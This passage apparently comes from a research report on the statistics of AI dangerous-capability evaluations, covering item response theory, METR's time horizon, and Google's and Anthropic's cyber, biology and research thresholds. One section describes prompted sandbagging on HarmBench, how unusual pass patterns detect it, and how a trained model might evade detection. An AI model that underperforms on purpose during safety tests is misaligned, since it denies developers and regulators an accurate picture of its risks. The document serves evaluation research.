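*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach on a security task. Ten inexpensive models searched for 95 known vulnerabilities in real software, four times with an added briefing about the code and four times without. The models received the files containing each flaw, and another model judged whether they had found it. The security company AISLE built the benchmark from flaws its own AI system had discovered. Buran worked on both studies.

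Of the combinations of model, vulnerability and condition that succeeded at least once in four passes, 62% also failed at least once. These make up about a third of all 1,900 combinations, which implies a flip rate between 16% and 22%.

The table compares how well four fits predict data left out of the fitting. Each number is the loss relative to the best fit, with its standard error in brackets.

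| | Ordinary (binomial) | Beta-Binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 155.0 (21.4) | best fit |
| Two-parameter | 110.4 (21.1) | 5.6 (6.3) |

Letting items differ in discrimination improved the fit by about 45 in the ordinary version, but brought no improvement in the version that allowed for excess variation. Some apparent differences in discrimination may therefore arise because the ordinary version has no other way to account for AI models doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular items. The evidence for the two-parameter formula on the eight safety benchmarks comes from data with only one response per item, which don't allow this check.

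(At one point, Simecek and colleagues write that a smaller κ means that attempts agree less than independent coin tosses would. Their formula implies the opposite, and so does their conclusion that repeated passes were more correlated than binomial sampling allows.)

The extra term doesn't identify the cause. A model may have a lasting strength on certain vulnerabilities, or a problem such as a faulty tool may have affected all its attempts at an item. Only a lasting strength would persist after release.

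### Short tests and unusual patterns of passes

Once evaluators know the item parameters, they can shorten a test by choosing the most informative items. An item's information, aᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ), is highest when discrimination is high and the model has a 50% chance of passing. A computer can also adapt the test as it runs, re-estimating ability after each answer and choosing the next item to suit the new estimate.

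Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full scores on three benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The advantage faded as the tests grew longer, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. They also built a fixed 25-item test for each of the three underlying traits they identified in the benchmarks. The test for refusal strictness had a typical error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items, but the test for the contextual-harm trait had nearly the same error as random items (0.065 compared with 0.067).

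When a model's own answers vary, a short adaptive test choosing among equally discriminating items picks the ones whose results are most likely to change. This happens because the factor Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) is half the flip rate of an item with pass probability Pᵢ. A ten-item test of such items could have a flip rate close to 50%. The ability estimate may still be useful, but the list of items passed would be a poor guide to what the model can do.

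Which items a model passes can also show that something is wrong with the test result. Even in the Rasch model, the total is sufficient only for estimating ability, and some patterns with the same total are much less likely than others. The person-fit statistic l_z measures this:

l_z = (ℓ − E(ℓ)) / SD(ℓ), where ℓ = Σ [xᵢ ln Pᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ)]

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the observed pattern, and E(ℓ) and SD(ℓ) are its expected value and standard deviation for a test-taker of that ability. On a test with five items of difficulty −2 and five of difficulty +2, a model that passes only the five easy items has an ability estimate of 0 and an l_z of +1.2. A model that passes three easy items and two hard ones has the same total and ability estimate, but an l_z of −2.7.

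This makes it possible to detect some forms of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately changes its behaviour during a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used system prompts to make models unusually cautious on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. In some runs the models were cautious on every item, and in others only on one category of harm or only when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers set the detection cutoff so that it would falsely flag 10% of ordinary models.

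| Sandbagging | Flagged by unusual pattern |
|---|---|
| One harm category | 90% |
| Trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every item | 35% |

A model that changes its behaviour on every item looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. A second check compared each model's ability on 40 items with an earlier estimate, and it flagged 84% of the runs in which the change applied to every item. Together the two checks caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind. The second check needs an earlier estimate based on honest answers, which a developer may not have for a new model. The models were also changing their behaviour in response to prompts, and a model trained to hide its ability might fail in a pattern that looks natural.

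These benchmarks measure refusals and truthfulness, so the "ability" is mostly a tendency to behave in a certain way. Models with matching ability can still differ on many items. In 41 of 8,911 model pairs, a 40-item test could not distinguish the two models on any of the eight benchmarks, yet the models disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the full set. Each model answered each item only once, so part of that disagreement is run-to-run variation.

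The Rasch model can also help find faulty items. If it holds, stronger AI models should be more likely than weaker ones to pass each item. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, Truong and colleagues (2025) looked for items that broke this pattern in nine benchmarks. In the best case, experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious items were invalid, because of problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys or graders that treated "$7.00" and "7" as different answers.

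### Average accuracy or an underlying trait

Whether two models with equal totals are equally capable depends partly on what capability means. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should define capability before interpreting a score. If it is average accuracy on a set of questions, equal totals mean equal measured capability by definition. If it is an underlying trait that produces the answers, accuracy is only evidence about it, and models with the same accuracy can differ in ability.

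Psychometricians have long disagreed about what to do with an item that doesn't fit the formula. Followers of Rasch treat the formula as a requirement. They think the item belongs to a different test and should be removed so that the total keeps its meaning. Others keep the item and choose a formula that describes it. Removing items from a test of dangerous capabilities is risky, because an item that behaves differently from the rest may represent a separate and important step in an attack.

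Jo and Wilson also consider theories that involve several skills. In one, a model passes an item only if it has mastered every skill the item requires, apart from occasional slips and lucky guesses. This theory suits an attack in which every step is necessary. A single ability score cannot represent it, because such a score lets great strength in one skill make up for lacking another entirely. In another theory, any one of the skills may be enough, which suits an attack with several possible routes.

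A comparison of four theories covered seven open models and eight language tasks. Average accuracy and IRT mostly produced the same rankings. The two skill-based theories gave similar scores for most skills but clearly different scores for social reasoning, because one of them could attribute the same failures to a lack of world knowledge. Both theories scored the same model answers, so the difference came from their assumptions about the tasks.

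Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, criticise both average scores and IRT. They argue that an average depends on the benchmark as well as on the system. An average of 79.8% on a mathematics test also doesn't indicate whether the model will pass a particular easy or hard question. IRT does predict individual results, but its parameters depend on which models and items the evaluator included, as the FUSE difficulties illustrate.

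Their alternative is to rate what each item requires without looking at any model's results. They wrote rubrics for 18 dimensions, such as logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge, and had a language model rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks. Each tested model then gets an ability level on each dimension. In their simplified example, a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is too low. A predictor trained on these ratings did better than those based on the question text, especially on new tasks. The 15 models they tested are from 2025 or earlier, and the ratings depend on how well the rubrics cover what makes a task difficult.

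Jo and Wilson discuss a practical defence of average accuracy, which is that benchmarks are engineering tools, and a simple number that tracks progress is useful even if nobody has defined the ability it reflects. They accept this for rapid development, but object when people later use the same number to support a broader claim. Safety gates often rely on such a claim, because they use a test score as evidence of what an attacker could do. Another view is that a benchmark should mainly predict real-world outcomes. This is closer to the purpose of a safety threshold, but there are few cases of the severe harms that thresholds are meant to prevent, so the predictions are hard to check.

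None of the IRT formulas accounts for how dangerous an item is. Discrimination measures how well an item separates the tested models, so an item that strong models pass only slightly more often than weak ones gets a low weight. If that item is the step that makes an attack possible, an evaluator would still want to know about every pass on it.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon uses a similar curve but takes difficulty from people instead of from other models' results. In the method METR introduced in March 2025, the difficulty of a task is the logarithm of the time that a skilled person needs for it. For each AI agent, METR fits

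P(success) = logistic(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the human time and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. The slope β belongs to the agent, whereas in the two-parameter formula the discrimination belongs to the item.

If every agent had the same slope and every task counted equally, the number of successes would determine the horizon, as in the Rasch model. Because each agent has its own slope, the lengths of the tasks it completes also affect the horizon. An agent that succeeds on nearly all short tasks and fails nearly all long ones has a steeper curve than an agent with the same total whose successes are spread over short and long tasks.

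Two such agents can have the same 50% horizon and differ greatly in reliability. An agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which its predicted success is 80%, is its 50% horizon h divided by 2^(1.39/β), where β is the slope. If the 50% horizon is two hours, the 80% horizon is about 46 minutes for an agent with a slope of 1 and about 18 minutes for one with a slope of 0.5.

METR estimates the uncertainty by resampling groups of related tasks, the tasks within each group and the attempts at each task, so the interval covers both the choice of tasks and run-to-run variation. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon on software tasks at about two and a quarter hours, with a wide 95% interval of roughly one to four and a half hours. Based on this estimate and other evidence, METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, replicating itself outside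 human control or sabotaging AI developers.

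## Google's cyber alert threshold

Google published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. The framework sets capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for several kinds of severe harm, including cyberattacks. Google also sets an alert threshold below each one. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the capability threshold and draws up a response plan.

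According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a model would reach the capability threshold for cyber assistance if it made high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper than they were with the AI tools of 2024. Google DeepMind set the alert threshold well below that level, reasoning that if a model stayed under the alert threshold, no model developed before the next regular round of tests would reach the capability threshold. Google has not published either threshold as a number of solved challenges.

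### Four hard challenges in March and four in May

The main cyber benchmark has 50 hacking challenges from an outside vendor. Google DeepMind rates the easy ones at the level of a college student, the medium ones at that of a graduate student and the hard ones at that of an experienced professional. It ran the benchmark on the March and May 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The published counts cover 48 of the 50 challenges. The last two columns show every value consistent with those counts.

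| Difficulty | Solved in March | Solved in May | Solved by both versions | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (8) | 6 | 5 | 3–5 | 1–5 |
| Medium (28) | 11 | 13 | 0–11 | 2–24 |
| Hard (12) | 4 | 4 | 0–4 | 0–8 |
| All (48) | 21 | 22 | 3–20 | 3–37 |

The total rose by one, but the results of at least three challenges changed. The May version failed at least one easy challenge that the March version had solved, and solved at least two medium challenges that the March version had failed.

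It is unclear from the counts whether the two versions solved the same four hard challenges. The two sets probably overlap, because some hard challenges are likely easier for models than others. They could plausibly also differ, since successive OpenAI models with nearly equal totals reliably differed on 12% to 24% of the items in some tests. Google also did not publish how many attempts each version had, so even a list of the challenges with different results would not be enough to separate the effect of the update from chance.

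Google DeepMind concluded that the May version performed roughly as well as the March version, which is true of their total scores. But together, the two versions solved between four and eight different hard challenges. An alert threshold is supposed to warn that a later model may soon become dangerous, and eight would have been a stronger warning than four, because it would have meant that a modest update or luck was enough to bring two-thirds of the hard set within reach.

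### Challenges that stand for bottleneck skills

Which challenges a model solves matters more when the challenges represent different parts of an attack. Google's benchmark covers four skill areas: reconnaissance, developing hacking tools, using existing tools, and operational security, which means staying hidden during and after an attack.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains how the company connects these skills to real harm. Google DeepMind researchers studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases. Experts estimated what each phase had cost, and the researchers estimated how much of it AI could automate. The challenges in the benchmark test "individual bottleneck tasks", such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability.

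A simple cost model shows why a bottleneck matters. Suppose phase j accounts for a share cⱼ of an attack's cost, and a model removes a fraction rⱼ of that phase's cost. The share of the original cost that remains is

Σ cⱼ(1 − rⱼ)

For the attack to become ten times cheaper, this sum must be 0.1 or less. That is impossible if the model cannot help with a phase that accounts for more than a tenth of the cost. If it cannot help with a phase that accounts for 20%, the attack becomes at most five times cheaper, even if the model cuts the cost of every other phase to zero.

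Suppose only one of the 12 hard challenges tests the skill needed for that phase. A model that fails this challenge and solves the other 11 may be well short of the threshold. If its next version solves this challenge but fails one that matters little, the total stays at 11 even though the main obstacle to a much cheaper attack may be gone.

How much a model helps an attacker also depends on the attacker's own skills. A criminal group that can find targets and stay hidden, but cannot write exploits, gains much more from a model that solves exploit challenges than from one that solves the same number of reconnaissance challenges. Defenders also need to know which skills a model has. When it announced the evaluation framework behind the benchmark, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the framework would help security experts identify which defences are necessary and how to prioritise them.

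A single challenge measures a skill only roughly. A model that solves one exploit challenge instead of another has probably not gained or lost much skill, so changes between skill areas matter more than changes within one. Google's published charts for this benchmark group results by difficulty, not by skill area, so outsiders cannot check for either kind of change.

### One success is enough

In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind applies the any-success rule to these challenges, with 10 to 200 attempts at each, depending on the model and the difficulty. The table shows how likely a "solved" verdict is for three pass probabilities, assuming independent attempts.

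| Model | Attempts per challenge | Pass probability 0.1% | Pass probability 1% | Pass probability 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro | 10–30 | 1–3% | 10–26% | 40–79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, hard challenges | 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 7% | 53% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

A model with a 1% chance of passing a task on each attempt has a 10% chance of a "solved" verdict after 10 attempts and an 87% chance after 200. Google DeepMind says it gave newer models more attempts to get a better signal on difficult tasks where success is rare. This makes sense in a test for dangerous capabilities, because ten attempts would usually miss a capability that appears this rarely.

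The drawback is that "solved" means different things for models given different numbers of attempts. A model needs a 6.7% chance of passing per attempt to have an even chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts, but only 0.9% with 75 attempts and 0.35% with 200.

The rule also discards information about cost, which Google wants the benchmark to help estimate. A model with a 1% chance of solving a challenge needs 100 attempts on average to succeed once, while a model with a 50% chance needs two. Yet after 200 attempts, both will usually count as having solved it. The success rate on each challenge would therefore be more useful than the number of challenges solved.

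Rare successes are also more dangerous for some skills than for others. An attacker can test an exploit a hundred times on a private copy of the target software without anyone noticing. Repeated failures inside a monitored network could alert the defenders, so a 1% success rate at staying hidden is much less useful to an attacker.

### Why Gemini 2.5's score rose from 4 to 6

In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported a score of 6 for "Gemini 2.5 models" on the same 12 hard challenges, without explaining why it was higher than the 4 reported in spring. The score may have risen because Google released another version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. It may also be the best result among several models, since Google had also tested 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Deep Think.

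More attempts could have had the same effect without any change in the model. If the May version had a 0.3% chance of success per attempt on each of the eight hard challenges it had failed, another 100 attempts at each would solve about two more on average. The November report lists 100 attempts per challenge for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google has not said whether the spring tests used the same number.

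Combining the results of the two spring versions could also give a total of 6, if two of the hard challenges were solved by both. The published figures fit all of these explanations, so the rise from 4 to 6 is not clear evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro became more capable.

### Gemini 3 Pro on the old and new challenges

The final version of Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, nine as the designers had intended and two through unintended shortcuts. Google's experts read the transcripts and judged that the shortcuts had made those two only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them as intended. As a precaution, Google DeepMind therefore counted both as solved.

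With a total this high, little turnover is possible. Gemini 3 Pro can have failed at most one of the six challenges that Gemini 2.5 had solved, and it must have solved at least five that were new. However, the test conditions had changed too. Gemini 3 Pro had longer step limits than earlier models, a web search tool, a tool for reading long files and Python on Windows. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this prevents a strict comparison, and says that measuring the newest model accurately matters more than keeping the test the same. (It also lists larger attempt budgets among Gemini 3 Pro's advantages. That is true in comparison with the 2.0 models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts per challenge and Gemini 3 Pro only 75.)

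The result put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold. Google had expected models to become too capable for the old challenges and had commissioned 13 harder ones from the same vendor. Each simulates a complete attack, in which a model may have to scout the target, exploit a vulnerability, map the internal network and exploit a second vulnerability. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 from start to finish.

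Cybersecurity experts then reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached the capability threshold. By then Google had redefined the threshold as enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". It had removed the tenfold cost reduction from the definition, which left more to the experts' judgment.

The score of 0 out of 13 is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out whole attacks on its own. It is weaker evidence about how much the model could help a person. Suppose a challenge has four stages and a model passes each one 10% of the time. It then completes the whole challenge in one attempt out of 10,000. With 75 attempts at each of 13 such challenges, it would have a 91% chance of scoring zero. If it passed each stage 30% of the time, the chance of scoring zero would be only 0.04%. (Google lists 75 attempts for Gemini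 3 Pro but gives no separate number for the new set.)

A human attacker could take over whenever the model failed a stage, so even a model that scores zero might save the attacker considerable work. In spring 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that poor results on its older tests of autonomous hacking could not rule out dangerous assistance, because a model might still speed up people's work on parts of an attack that the tests did not cover. The new challenges cover more of an attack, but a model passes one only by completing it from start to finish, so the score does not count single stages. Google's experts could look for partial progress in the results, but Google has not published any such analysis.

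Gemini 3 Pro scored near the maximum on the old set and at the minimum on the new one, so a later model could improve considerably without changing either total much.

### Expert judgment and the safety margin

Google DeepMind says it builds a safety margin into its decisions to allow for uncertainty, including the limits of its evaluations and its understanding of the threats. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, it labels the model as possibly having reached it and adds safeguards on that basis. It did this for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but later analysis persuaded Google that the model had been below the threshold.

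This approach makes a decision less sensitive to chance than a fixed cutoff would. If Gemini 3 Pro had solved 10 or 12 hard challenges instead of 11 on a repeat of the test, the experts would probably have reached the same conclusion. They can also see the individual results, so they can consider which challenges the model solved.

Outsiders cannot tell how much weight the experts gave to particular challenges. Google has not given a number for the safety margin or said how many of the 13 new challenges a model would have to solve to change the experts' conclusion. Independent testers, who provided a partial check, found that Gemini 3 Pro worked faster than people on some well-defined tasks but had more difficulty with hard ones. Google judged this consistent with its own results.

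### Relying on tests of an earlier version

Google does not repeat every test on every version of a model. In May 2025 it repeated only some of the cyber tests, because cyber assistance was the only area where the March version had reached an alert threshold. For weapons of mass destruction, AI research and deceptive behaviour, it relied on the March results. It assumed that capabilities grow roughly continuously, so a small update should not move a model from below an alert threshold to a capability threshold.

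Google DeepMind used a similar approach for Gemini 3 Pro. The old cyber challenges were run on the final version, but the outside safety tests, the tests of stealth and situational awareness, and the full set of weapons tests were run on a "similar earlier version". Google DeepMind considered the earlier version's results valid because its general evaluations, which cover areas such as reasoning, coding and model behaviour, had shown no material change in capability. As a precaution, it also ran a limited number of weapons tests on the final version and saw no need to repeat the rest.

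The approach saves time, because developers produce many candidate versions and expert red-teaming takes longer than an automated benchmark. Skipping a test is also reasonable if the earlier version was far below the threshold and the later one is nearly the same.

Its weakness is that general scores can hide changes in specific skills. According to the Google DeepMind model card, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 70.4% to 75.6% on a code-writing benchmark between March and May and also improved on a code-editing benchmark. It did slightly worse on every other benchmark with results for both versions. Google described overall performance as similar, with a significant improvement in code. An average over all these tests could have hidden the coding improvement, even though coding is useful for hacking.

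Google's tests also show that results on individual challenges can change abruptly. In the tests of stealth and situational awareness, the earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 models on two challenges, "read logs" and "approved directories", and much worse on a third, "Oversight Pattern". The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was based on Gemini 3 Pro, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a success rate of almost 100% on three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google noticed this because it evaluated Gemini 3.1 Pro fully instead of carrying over the old results. The model still did not reach the alert threshold, because it performed inconsistently on the other challenges.

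The risk of carrying over results therefore depends on how close the earlier version was to a threshold. Google's decision to run the cyber challenges on the final version of Gemini 3 Pro fits this principle. Its handling of the weapons tests is harder to defend, because Google had initially been unable to clear Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in that area. Google answers that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the weapons alert threshold under the revised framework.

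### Framework version 3.1

Google published version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The framework's alert thresholds may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information, so they need not be scores. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that the model is still far from the capability threshold, Google may move the alert threshold.

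Google has also changed how it describes the distance between the two thresholds. In spring 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that alert thresholds were "significantly below" the capability thresholds. The glossary of version 3.1 describes them as "marginally earlier". If this reflects a real change, an alert now gives less warning, and Google has less room for error when it carries over results between versions.

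The rule for retesting has changed too. At the time of the Gemini 3 Pro report, a later version of a model needed a new risk assessment if it had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Under version 3.1 of the framework, it needs one only if Google also believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To decide this, Google DeepMind looks at the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may run a lighter version of its dangerous-capability tests. These tests could detect changes that general benchmarks miss, but the framework makes them optional.

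Version 3.1 also introduces Tracked Capability Levels, which are thresholds for significant but not severe harm. One covers weapons and another covers stealth and situational awareness, but none covers cyberattacks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review published by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes these levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability and for not specifying who can block a release.

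### What Google publishes about individual challenges

Google has published no results for individual challenges in this cyber benchmark for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it did not publish totals either. Google DeepMind wrote only that the model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and had reached the alert threshold, but not the capability threshold. The commentator Zvi noted the lack of detail in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Kahn and Nolan (2025) had earlier reported, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that the safety report on that model appeared weeks after its release and that one governance expert called it "meager".

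The Gemini 3 Pro report is more open in other areas, with a separate score for each stealth, situational-awareness and AI-research task. A full description of the cyber challenges could help attackers or spoil the test, but Google could number the challenges and publish each one's skill area, successes and attempts. That would show which results changed between model versions without revealing the solutions. Version 3.1 of the framework does not commit Google to publishing such results. Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information, possibly including test results, with government authorities if a model reaches a capability threshold and poses a material risk that safeguards have not reduced.

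Google released Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026, first to selected cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. Its cybersecurity chapter, about seven pages long, covers the capability threshold, how Google drew out the model's abilities, and independent testing. Even complete results for Argon would not show which cyber challenges it had started or stopped solving since Gemini 3.1 Pro, because that comparison also requires the older model's result on each challenge.

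## Anthropic's capability thresholds

Unlike Google, Anthropic published numerical cutoffs for many of its dangerous-capability tests in 2025. It used them to apply its Responsible Scaling Policy, which then assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of required safeguards. A model needed the stricter ASL-3 or ASL-4 safeguards if it crossed the corresponding capability threshold, and Anthropic also applied ASL-3 when it could not rule out that a model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. In 2026 Anthropic replaced this system with an overall judgement of risk, in which test scores are one of several kinds of evidence.

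### Pass criteria in the 2025 system cards

Anthropic reports its tests in system cards, documents that accompany new models. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes a threshold for software engineering. It is based on 42 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark in which a model repairs faults in real programs. Each problem would take an engineer more than an hour. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the number of problems to 45. The criterion in the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 is "Averaged over 10 trials achieving a pass rate of greater than 50%" on the 45 problems, or an average of more than 22.5 problems solved.

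| Model | Problems solved (average) | Share | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4 of 42 | 36.7% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.4 of 42 | 43.8% | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.4 of 45 | 45.3% | 22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% | 22.5 |

This rule uses the average solve rate, so it doesn't matter which problems a model solves. Adding three problems also made little difference. If the 45 problems include the earlier 42, Opus 4.5 solved between 18 and 21 of the original set, so its score on that set would at most equal the old threshold.

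In DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion, a biological test with ten pathogens, a model reached the threshold if it produced a viable design that evaded multiple screening methods "for at least one pathogen", so it did not have to succeed on all ten. In all three cards, models produced designs that were viable or designs that evaded screening, but never one that met both requirements.

Whether a rule requires passing "at least one" item or "all" items matters a great deal when results vary. If each of ten items has a 90% pass probability, the model passes nine on average but passes all ten in only 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰), and two runs give different all-items verdicts 45% of the time. If each item instead has a 10% pass probability, the model passes one on average but meets an at-least-one rule in 65% of runs.

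Anthropic applied an all-items rule to four tasks from LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark. A model had to match human experts on all four. Opus 4 reached the human level on three and fell well short on the fourth, which tests the reading of scientific figures. Six months later, Opus 4.5 beat the human baseline on the same three tasks and again missed it on the fourth. Because both models had already met the standard on the other three tasks, the verdict depended only on figure reading.

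Another test had 33 questions about biological weapons, and its threshold was 27 answers as good as an expert's. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17 questions, but the two sets could have had as few as one question in common. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 only the ASL-2 safeguards, because Opus 4 had done better in trials with human participants, in expert red-teaming and on longer tasks. The company gave the 33 questions little weight because it considered the human grading unreliable.

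### Results close to the line

Averaging over ten runs makes a wrong decision less likely when a model's score is near a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 22.5 of 45 problems, and a model solves 21 on average with a flip rate of 0.20. By the flip-rate formula, its single-run score has a standard deviation of 2.1 problems, so one run exceeds the threshold about 24% of the time. The average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 0.67 problems and exceeds the threshold about 1% of the time.

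The example resembles Opus 4.5, but Anthropic has not published a flip rate for that model. Even at a flip rate of 0.50, about the highest possible at that average, a ten-run average would cross the line only 8% of the time, so the finding that Opus 4.5 was below the line is fairly secure. The gain of 0.6 problems over Sonnet 4.5 is not as secure, because at a flip rate of 0.20 the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard deviation of 0.95 problems.

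Crossing this threshold would have changed little by then, because Anthropic had already put ASL-3 security in place and considered its models "arguably at this point". The result was closer on Internal AI Research Evaluation Suite 2, a set of scaled-down research projects, where Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. A score below 0.6 ruled out that a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, while a higher score meant the company had to look more closely.

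Anthropic gave no margin of error for that score, but its earlier cards give a rough idea of one. Anthropic reported a score of 0.365 for Sonnet 4 on this suite in May 2025 and 0.403 for the same model in September. The difference is more than nine times the 0.004 by which Opus 4.5 crossed the 0.6 threshold. It may reflect changes to the test more than chance, since Anthropic had suspected in May that prompts written for an older model were lowering the scores. Either way, a margin of 0.004 is almost no evidence of which side of 0.6 Opus 4.5 belongs on.

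A trial with human participants came just as close. PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for a difficult virology task, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic had set the threshold in advance at twice the control group's score. Participants using Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668, which was 1.97 times the control group's score and 0.01 short of the threshold. They also did not meet a second criterion, based on critical errors. Anthropic concluded that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards but wrote that the case was "less clear" than it would have liked.

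In other tests, the result depended on whether Anthropic used the model's best attempt or its average. On a task where the model had to improve a weaker model's performance, Opus 4.5's best run scored 0.975, above the threshold of 0.9, but its average was below it. Anthropic counted this as crossing the threshold. For the creative biology questions, Anthropic preferred the average. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.48, but the best of 30 answers to each question averaged 0.79. Anthropic argued that an attacker could not tell which of the 30 was right. That is a good reason to treat these questions differently from hacking challenges, where an attacker usually knows when an exploit has worked.

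The cards also contain declines that a summary can hide. On the hard variant of a forecasting task, Sonnet 4.5's best run just matched the expert error of 5.30. Opus 4.5's best run missed that threshold with an error of 5.71, although Anthropic described "marked improvements across all tasks" in that suite. On two long virology tasks, scores went from 0.89 for Sonnet 4.5 to 0.845 for Opus 4.5 and from 0.88 to 0.912, so the average barely changed. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 had exceeded both earlier scores, but its score on the first task was lower. Both models were above the 0.80 threshold on both tasks, so the mistake had no effect on the safeguards.

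Before making its decision, Anthropic also tested several snapshots from different stages of training. Some did better on weapons tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic combined the highest scores into one assessment, so the combined results could be stronger than any single snapshot's. This reduces the risk of missing an ability that fades during training, but it also makes a score more likely to cross a threshold by chance.

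### Why the lines stopped working

Most of these tests were rule-out tests, which used short tasks that were easier than the dangerous work. A model that failed the short tasks was assumed to be unable to do the dangerous work. If a model passed, Anthropic needed other evidence to judge whether it could. Once models passed most of the tests, Anthropic could no longer base a decision on the results.

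Opus 4.5 had reached that stage for AI research. Anthropic based its conclusion partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily. None thought it could replace an entry-level researcher, though nine reported that it had at least doubled their productivity. Anthropic also promised to write sabotage risk reports for any later model that was clearly more capable, so it would no longer have to decide exactly when a model had crossed the research threshold.

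Version 3 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, made the change general. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had found fixed capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example was biology, where Claude models passed most of the quick tests. Anthropic could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies ended.

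Besides measurement, Anthropic's reasons included slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest security requirements alone. It separated what it would do regardless of what other companies did from what it recommended for the whole industry.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has capability thresholds, but no test scores define them. They cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, opportunities for AI systems to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. A model crosses the research threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Whether a model could do this is a judgement that no benchmark score can settle. Anthropic wrote that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would determine whether a model had crossed a threshold.

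The policy requires Risk Reports every three to six months in place of fixed thresholds. Each report must explain how the models' capabilities, the possible threats and the safeguards relate to one another. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

An overall judgement, like Google's expert reviews, is less sensitive to chance than a fixed cutoff. But a cutoff set in advance commits a company before it knows the result, and outsiders can check whether the company followed it. Anthropic acknowledged the problem with overall judgements in its policy, noting that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

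Reactions to the new policy were divided. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the Risk Reports for their transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. On balance, GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that people had based important decisions on, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

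### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8

The first large test of the new approach was Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Anthropic decided not to release the model generally because of its "large increase in capabilities", and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so this restriction did not depend on the model crossing a threshold.

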